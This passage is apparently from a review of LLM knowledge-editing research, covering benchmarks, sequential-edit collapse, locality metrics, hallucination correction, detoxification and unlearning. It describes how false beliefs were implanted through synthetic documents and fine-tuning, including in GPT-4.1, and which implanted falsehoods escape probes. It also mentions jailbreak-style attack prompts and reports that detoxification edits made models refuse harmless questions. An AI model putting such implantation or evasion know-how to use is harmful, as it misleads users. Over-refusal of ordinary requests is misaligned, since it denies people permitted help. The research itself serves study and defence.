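| With an instruction | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Without teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| With a judge | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop comes when the model has to stop by itself. The drop is even larger without the instruction, with ROME falling from 95.4 to 47.8 percent and FT-M from 100 to 20.2. Typically, the edited model gives the right answer and then keeps generating text. It may repeat "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times, or say that April Fools' Day ends on "April 1st" and then add "ends at noon on April 2nd". This is unsurprising, since ROME's objective raises the probability of the new answer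 but doesn't cover what should come after it.

The judge is instructed to mark a repeated answer as wrong, so some edits count as failures because the model did not stop after answering, though it may well have learned the fact. A user would still see a faulty answer, but the remedy might be different.

GRACE fails for another reason. A four-word instruction is apparently enough to move the hidden state outside the stored edit's radius. Yang and colleagues attribute GRACE's decline mainly to errors after the correct answer, but in their figures most of the loss occurs before the model can generate anything past the answer.

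All three models in the study have seven or eight billion parameters. The study also leaves out editors that put the new fact in the prompt, such as IKE. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these editors may do better at answering questions.

### A thousand edits in a row

Anyone who maintains a model will have to correct it repeatedly. Yang and colleagues therefore made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another to the same model. These are the results for Llama-2-7b-chat under the realistic test:

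| Method | Accuracy, single edits | Accuracy after 1,000 | Locality, single edits | Locality after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 84.8% | 7.2% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 89.1% | 0.0% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 92.9% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 88.1% | 0.0% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 99.9% | 18.4% |

FT-M averaged 40.5 percent accuracy over the three models. Yang and colleagues give 9.3 percent as the average for the other methods, but that matches their table only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 2.8 percent. FT-M's success is also limited, because it kept many of the new answers but changed nearly all the unrelated ones.

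ROME and MEMIT scored only 11.4 and 5.7 percent on Llama-2-7b-chat even under the usual test, so the strict test does not explain their collapse. MEMIT did best when it applied all 1,000 edits as a single batch, but on Llama 3 no combination of method and batch size reached 30 percent. When Yang and colleagues gave MEMIT five successive batches of 20, accuracy on the first batch fell sharply as later ones were applied, and each new batch was less successful than the one before.

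Gupta and colleagues had described a similar decline in two older models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. With ROME, the model at first lost earlier edits gradually. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit disabled it, moving the layer's weights about 400 times as far as a normal edit. Yang and colleagues used a later version of ROME that corrects an inconsistency in how it computes keys, but its scores still ended near zero.

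A disabled model loses general language abilities as well as facts. Gupta and colleagues also tested the edited models on four ordinary language tasks, including judging the sentiment of a sentence and recognising paraphrases. Performance declined gradually as the edits accumulated, then collapsed at the same point as the model's memory for facts. *Editing the Mind of Giants* (Hsueh, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also lists the loss of general abilities among the side effects of editing. None of the survey's six measures tests for this loss directly. Locality would cover it in principle, but a sample of short factual questions will not show whether a model can still follow an argument.

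EtCon, the 2026 method that follows fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, narrows the gap considerably. Li and colleagues again let the models answer freely and measured 75.1 percent accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and 70.7 percent on Llama 3 after 1,000 successive QAEdit edits. FT-M reached 14.6 and 34.1 percent in the same tests. EtCon's accuracy on reworded prompts was about 63 percent for both models, so the models had not merely memorised the prompts. Its accuracy on zsRE with Llama 3 fell from 73.5 percent after 1,000 edits to 58.2 percent after 3,000.

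Most of the gain comes from the reinforcement learning. When Li and colleagues added this second stage to FT-M on zsRE, accuracy rose from 16.6 to 62.9 percent, and with AlphaEdit it rose from 18.7 to 50.4 percent. Applying the same stage to an unedited model gave only 5.2 percent. This fits their argument that the earlier methods had stored many facts that the model failed to use. But the second stage trains the model on the edited questions and rewards clean, consistent answers, so it directly optimizes for what the realistic test measures.

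Reinforcement learning also can't repair a model that is already broken. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B scored zero on QAEdit and on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, and reinforcement learning raised neither score. With EtCon, the model's CoQA score fell only from 70.1 to 69.4, and its score on a broad Chinese-language exam fell from 79.5 to 78.5.

### Does the usual locality score detect damage?

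On CounterFact, the usual locality score is the share of out-of-scope prompts for which the edited model still assigns a higher probability to the original answer than to the new one. After the edit about Curie, Millikan's field counts as preserved as long as "physics" remains more probable than "medicine", even if the model would now answer "chemistry". On zsRE, the locality score is usually the share of the dataset's answer tokens that the edited model predicts correctly under teacher forcing.

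Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, tested how sensitive these scores are by varying the weight in MEMIT's objective that determines how strongly it protects old facts. They reduced the weight in steps, ten-thousandfold in total, and at each step inserted 2,000 facts into Llama 3 as one batch. They then compared the usual scores with top-1 agreement, the share of out-of-scope prompts for which the most probable next token is the same before and after editing.

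| Weight on old facts | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, top-1 agreement | zsRE, usual score | zsRE, top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 89.3% | 100% | 38.5% | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 95.4% | 39.4% | 82.6% |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.4% | 43.6% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 74.1% | 42.9% | 29.4% |

On CounterFact, the usual score changes by less than three points, while top-1 agreement falls by more than twenty. On zsRE, the usual score rises as the model's behaviour moves further from the original, perhaps because 2,000 edits in zsRE's format train the model to answer in that style.

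One problem is that the zsRE score compares the model's output with the dataset's answers, and the unedited Llama 3 matched those on only about a third of the questions. It scored 40.6 percent on that third and still scored 37.6 percent on the questions it got wrong. A model can score on questions it gets wrong because the test supplies earlier words of the answer. Given "Massachusetts", for example, it can guess "Institute of Technology" from that word alone.

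The choice of score also affects which method does better. In the zsRE tests, AlphaEdit is ahead of MEMIT on the usual score, 45.3 to 43.3 percent, but behind on top-1 agreement, 32.6 to 46.0 percent. The tests applied all the edits in one batch, so they don't measure AlphaEdit's protection over a long sequence of edits.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the edited model with the model before editing, as the survey's locality formula does. Mitchell and colleagues had also measured SERAC's side effects that way in 2022. On this point the survey's definition is better than much of the testing that came after it. In EtCon's results, for example, the unedited Qwen model scores only 36.2 percent for locality on QAEdit, which would be impossible if the score compared the model with itself. The model's answers may therefore have changed more than the small fall to 32.3 percent after editing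 suggests.

Top-1 agreement is also limited because it covers only the next token, as Liu and colleagues partly acknowledge. If a model begins its answers with "The", that token can stay the same while the fact that follows changes.

### Does the survey recommend the right family for each need?

Wang and colleagues recommend external memorization for making very many edits with limited computing power, and say that it disturbs the model's other knowledge very little. GRACE did preserve other knowledge, with a locality of 1.000 on all three models after 1,000 edits. But it answered only about 2 percent of the edited questions, and a method that almost never takes effect will preserve everything else. WISE answered more of them, but its locality on QAEdit fell to between 0.3 and 18.4 percent. These results don't settle whether the recommendation holds for all external memorization methods,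 because neither Yang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested SERAC or IKE.

Wang and colleagues recommend global optimization when generality matters most, but warn that it is weaker on locality. Yang and colleagues' single-edit results only partly support the recommendation. On QAEdit's rewordings, FT-M averaged 54.6 percent over the three models and MEMIT 50.0, but on CounterFact's, FT-M averaged 42.0 percent and MEMIT 53.3. The warning is better supported, since FT-M's locality on QAEdit averaged 80.0 percent, compared with 93.6 for ROME. Wang and colleagues also say that fine-tuning does not scale to multiple edits, yet in Yang and colleagues' study FT-M kept far more of its 1,000 edits than any other method.

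The survey says local modification has good locality, which is true for single edits. It also warns that performance "might deteriorate with more edits performed", but this understates the problem. Within 1,000 successive edits, models edited with ROME or MEMIT lost nearly all the edits and most of their other answers.

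## Can editing correct a model's errors and remove harmful knowledge?

In their chapter on applications, Wang and colleagues describe using knowledge editing to keep question-answering systems up to date, update fact-checking models, and make generated text more accurate. They illustrate fact checking with the men's marathon record, which Kelvin Kiptum took from Eliud Kipchoge in 2023. After being edited to reflect this change, a model should label as false the claim that Kipchoge holds the record.

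The survey's question-answering example changes the capital of Kazakhstan from "Astana" to "Nur-Sultan", but Kazakhstan had gone back to the name Astana in September 2022, a year before the survey first appeared. The edit would replace a correct answer with an outdated one. No editing method would prevent this, because none of them checks whether the requested answer is correct.

Neither of the two text-generation examples corrects a model's facts. FRUIT uses a language model to update outdated Wikipedia articles but doesn't update the model itself. The targets in MEND's text-generation test were ten-token continuations written by another language model, not factual corrections. The chapter cites only research experiments and gives no example of an editor in a deployed product.

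The survey covers harmful knowledge much more briefly. It has one sentence on DINM, a method for reducing toxic output, and one on DEPN, a method for finding neurons that hold private data. It also gives fairness and malicious editing a paragraph each among the future directions.

### Correcting real mistakes

A test of error correction needs questions that the model gets wrong, and the older datasets don't guarantee this. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found that an unedited Llama 2 model scored between 37 and 61 percent on three of these datasets. They built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, by turning facts from Wikidata into questions and keeping those that a model answered wrongly. They tried seven editing methods on about 2,000 such errors for each of three models with seven or eight billion parameters.

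The fine-tuning method FT-M scored almost 100 percent on the older datasets but corrected only about 60 percent of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. MEMIT's scores dropped by a similar amount. GRACE and ICE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, corrected the most.

GRACE's success is surprising, since models edited with it gave almost no right answers on QAEdit. The results probably differ because HalluEditBench measures correction with the original question, whereas the QAEdit test puts an instruction in front of it. When Huang, Chen and colleagues reworded the questions, reversed them or made them multiple-choice, the model edited with GRACE did worse than the unedited one. Only ICE improved performance more than slightly on these variants.

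The edits also had large side effects. The locality questions concerned the same subject as the edit, which makes them harder than the unrelated questions in most locality tests. For example, a question about OpenAI's chief executive might follow an edit that changed its chief scientist. On Llama 3 and Mistral, every method except FT-M and ICE changed more than 60 percent of the answers to these questions.

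The researchers also challenged each corrected answer up to ten times, with messages such as "Your answer to the original question is wrong." Corrections made with ICE and GRACE, the two methods that corrected the most errors, were among the least stable. Corrections made with ROME and MEMIT held up well in Llama 3 and Mistral, but not in Llama 2.

### Do corrections carry into reasoning?

A multi-hop question requires a model to combine several facts. To answer "Who is the son of the president of the USA?", it must identify the president and then the president's son. MQuAKE, a dataset that the survey describes, tests whether an edit to the first fact changes the final answer. It has 9,218 test cases based on invented facts and 1,825 based on real changes.

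MQuAKE's developers also proposed a method called MeLLo, which stores edits as text and leaves the model's weights alone. For the question about the president's son, it works roughly like this:

1. The model breaks the question into parts and starts with "Who is the president of the USA?"
2. It gives a provisional answer from what it already knows, such as "Trump".
3. MeLLo searches its memory for the edited fact closest to that part of the question, and finds "The president of the USA is Biden".
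4. The model takes this fact into account and moves on to the president's son.

The survey calls MeLLo's performance on this task "outstanding", but newer tests are much less favourable. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, assembled 1,500 problems that each depend on several facts: 500 multi-hop questions from Wikidata, 500 coding tasks and 500 mathematics problems. They asked each model about every fact ten times and treated the fact as unknown if the right answer was not the most common response. Then they supplied the unknown facts in one of three ways and gave the model the full problem. A model passed only if its final answer was right and its reasoning included every necessary fact.

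These are the pass rates on the multi-hop questions:

| Model | No new facts | Facts in the prompt | Fine-tuning | MeLLo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | 12.5% | 13.1% | 12.7% | 11.0% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 10.3% | 77.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 22.9% | 70.8% | not tested | not tested |

Putting the facts in the prompt helped Qwen and GPT greatly but did almost nothing for Llama. MeLLo did no better than supplying no facts. It improved when its memory held the missing facts for all 500 questions, but Qwen-3 8B still passed only 24.7 percent, compared with 51.5 percent when all those facts were in its prompt. The main comparison does not include locate-then-edit methods such as ROME.

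The extra facts made little difference on coding and mathematics because the models already contained more of the relevant facts. Qwen-3 8B passed 27.2 percent of the coding tasks without the extra facts and 27.8 percent with them in the prompt. Having the facts was also not always enough to solve a task. With the missing facts in its prompt, OpenAI's o4-mini used all the required facts in 77.0 percent of coding tasks but passed only 40.6 percent.

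Feng and colleagues emphasise that correct new facts can make a model perform worse, but their results only partly support this. When they put a question's own missing facts in the prompt and did not ask for longer reasoning, every fall in the pass rate was within the margin of error. The pass rate clearly fell with MeLLo, and with longer reasoning in the two smaller Qwen models on mathematics. Longer reasoning still gave those two models more correct final answers in mathematics, but their pass rate fell because the written reasoning left out required facts.

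HalluEditBench also includes multi-hop questions with up to six steps. ICE scored slightly higher on them than the unedited model, while the other methods mostly scored lower.

Models that write out their reasoning before answering cause further problems for editing methods. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) edited Vision-R1, which accepts images as well as text and normally marks off its reasoning from its final answer. After fine-tuning or editing with WISE, none of its outputs kept to this format. With IKE, which only adds to the prompt, 85.5 percent did.

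Sometimes the model mentioned an edit in its reasoning and then rejected it. One edit relabelled a photograph of the UNAM Central Library in Mexico as Brasenose College, Oxford, and the model still identified the library. When IKE was tested with a different photograph from the one in the edit, edits succeeded 57.2 percent of the time if they were compatible with the image and 10.8 percent if they contradicted it. Huang, Wang and colleagues count rejecting such an edit as a failure, but the model was right about the library. For anyone who wants accurate answers, it seems better for a clear photograph to outweigh a false label.

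GRACE failed in a third way. In one example, its edit worked for the original photograph but not for another photograph of the same subject. Teacher forcing hid all these problems because the model never writes its own reasoning under it. WISE's score on contradictory images was 99 points lower when a judge read the reasoning as well as the answer.

The researchers' own system, also called CRANE, retrieves stored facts and trains the model to decide when to use them. It succeeded on 96.9 percent of the contradictory cases, but an irrelevant stored fact affected the reasoning or the answer on about a third of unrelated image questions.

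### Training on documents instead

Another way to change a fact is to train the model on many documents that take the new version for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this approach with AlphaEdit and with prompting. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Some were plausible, such as an invented recent news event, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

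For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. They then had a language model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and trained Llama on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. For AlphaEdit, they broke the same description into single-sentence edits. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one.

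The researchers tested whether each fact affected indirectly related tasks. For instance, if a model has learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, this should affect the code it writes for a smart oven or its estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that its training had included something false, and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns.

AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one detail of the story without the rest. Prompting worked well on the practical tasks, but the model tended to abandon the claim when challenged. Document training generally did well on both kinds of test, except with the most absurd facts. Longer reasoning hardly weakened the effect of document training. In a second model, Qwen3-32B, the reasoning shifted between accepting and rejecting the claim in at most 10 percent of cases.

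The comparison disadvantages AlphaEdit, which was designed for short facts, not stories. Slocum and colleagues gave it many more rewordings of each claim, but this did not consistently improve the results. Document training also required about 20 million tokens of synthetic text per fact, and the model afterwards brought up the implanted topic too often. Still, the results suggest that a fact needs to appear in many different contexts before a model will use it widely. When the researchers made the documents more varied without changing their number, the model answered direct questions about equally well but applied the fact much more often when answering indirect ones.

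The experiment inserted false facts, whereas a developer would usually want to insert true ones. True facts may be easier to insert, because the likelihood the original model assigned to a false fact was a good predictor of how well the training worked.

### Reducing toxic output

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, introduced DINM. (They are a different group from the survey's authors.) Most editors need a subject, such as "president of the USA", but a harmful request may have no clear subject. DINM instead starts from one harmful prompt $X$ with a safe response and an unsafe one. It runs both responses through the model and picks the layer where their hidden states differ most:

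$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \underset{\ell}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \lVert \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{safe}} - \mathbf{h}_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

It then adjusts only the second feed-forward matrix of that layer, using a few steps of gradient descent on this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -c\,\log p_{\text{edited}}(Y_{\text{safe}} \mid X, S) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{edited}}(\cdot \mid q, S)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{original}}(\cdot \mid q, S)\big)$$

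The first term, weighted by $c$, makes the safe response $Y_{\text{safe}}$ more likely. The second penalises changes to the model's response to an ordinary question $q$. $S$ is a fixed instruction to answer correctly if the request is reasonable, which DINM adds to every prompt.

To test it, they built a benchmark called SafeEdit from 540 harmful questions and 48 attack prompts, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. A classifier judged whether each response was safe. On four kinds of prompt that differed from the one in the edit, the average share of safe responses rose from 43.5 to 86.7 percent for Llama 2 and from 47.3 to 96.8 percent for Mistral.

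The edit does not deserve all the credit. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the added instruction and the edit separately. These are the shares of safe responses when both the question and the attack prompt were new:

| | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2% | 48.7% |
| Instruction only | 55.3% | 74.8% |
| Edit only | 52.2% | 60.6% |
| Both (DINM) | 77.5% | 93.6% |

On these prompts, the instruction alone did better than the edit alone, and combining them did better than either. On the prompt the edit was made for, the edit alone produced 97.8 percent safe responses for Llama 2 and 99.1 percent for Mistral, slightly better than the combination.

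DINM also made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked which city hosts the International Criminal Court, the edited models usually apologised and said they had no opinions. The developers also noticed that the models tended to repeat themselves.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, showed that this repetition can make an edit look successful. A safety classifier passes "Car. Car. Car. Car." because it contains nothing unsafe. With a fairly strong DINM edit, unsafe responses nearly disappeared, but Mistral, Ministral and Llama 3 produced almost nothing except repetition. Weaker edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe responses. Of the models tested, only Qwen2-7B gave safe responses without noticeable repetition.

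Dong and colleagues then counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures, chose the best settings for each model, and edited each model on ten harmful prompts, one after another. Failures declined steadily only in Llama 2, and even Qwen2-7B got worse after more than eight edits. They tried only one random order of edits, but a dependable method shouldn't depend on a favorable order. In tests across nine languages, DINM worked consistently only with Qwen2-7B, and for most models an edit made in English gave little protection in other languages.

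### Does editing erase anything?

The survey distinguishes editing, which it says updates general knowledge, from machine unlearning, which it defines as removing the influence of particular training examples. These aims are reasonably distinct, but the survey's own examples blur the difference. DEPN, which the survey classes as a local modification method of editing, is meant to remove private information. It raises each neuron's weight from zero to its trained value and adds up the resulting changes in the probability of the private text. It assumes that the neurons with the largest totals hold the information and switches them off. The survey gives no results for DEPN.

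An edit only has to change the model's answers, so the old information can stay in the weights. None of the survey's six measures tests whether someone could still extract it.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues argue that DINM does erase some of the toxicity in the weights it edits. They measured that toxicity with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal values. Two standard kinds of safety training left the measured toxicity almost unchanged but shifted the activations flowing into those weights. DINM reduced the measured toxicity without shifting the activations.

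However, the absence of a shift is not evidence of erasure. DINM changes only the last matrix in one layer, so the activations entering that matrix must stay the same for any given text. The reduction in toxicity was also only 2.72 percent, which fits suppression at least as well as erasure, and DINM's developers call their explanation hypothetical.

The document-training experiments give clearer evidence that old knowledge can survive. After training on the false baking temperature, Qwen's reasoning still described 350°F as common advice before giving 450°F. Llama used the false law of gravity to solve physics problems, but could still identify it as false when asked to find errors in a text. If old facts remain after 20 million tokens of training, a small edit to one matrix is unlikely to remove them. A changed answer therefore doesn't show that private or dangerous information is gone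 from the model.

### Biased and malicious edits

Wang and colleagues suggest that editing could make models fairer, for example by correcting a model's assumptions about people in a particular profession. The main obstacle, they acknowledge, is that fairness usually concerns groups, while an edit concerns one subject. Feng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Halevy and colleagues in which editing amplified social biases.

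The same tools can insert falsehoods deliberately. The survey warns that malicious edits could turn a model into a source of misinformation, especially when its weights are public, and it calls for editing methods that recognise and resist harmful inputs. Such methods would do little against an attacker who has the weights, because the attacker chooses which method to use. Attackers also don't always need public weights. Slocum and colleagues implanted false facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it on synthetic conversations, and it absorbed them more strongly than any smaller model in the series.

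Defenders therefore need ways to find falsehoods in a finished model. Slocum and colleagues put 20 false facts and 20 true ones into an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and trained probes to tell true statements from false. When tested on facts left out of their training, the probes caught most of the implanted falsehoods. But they missed the most plausible ones implanted by training on documents, which are the ones a propagandist would be most likely to choose. These included every false claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

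Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact too. This worked largely because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so it may not work on a model trained on different documents. Anyone who still has the original weights can reverse an edit by restoring them, but someone who has only the altered copy would first have to discover the edit.
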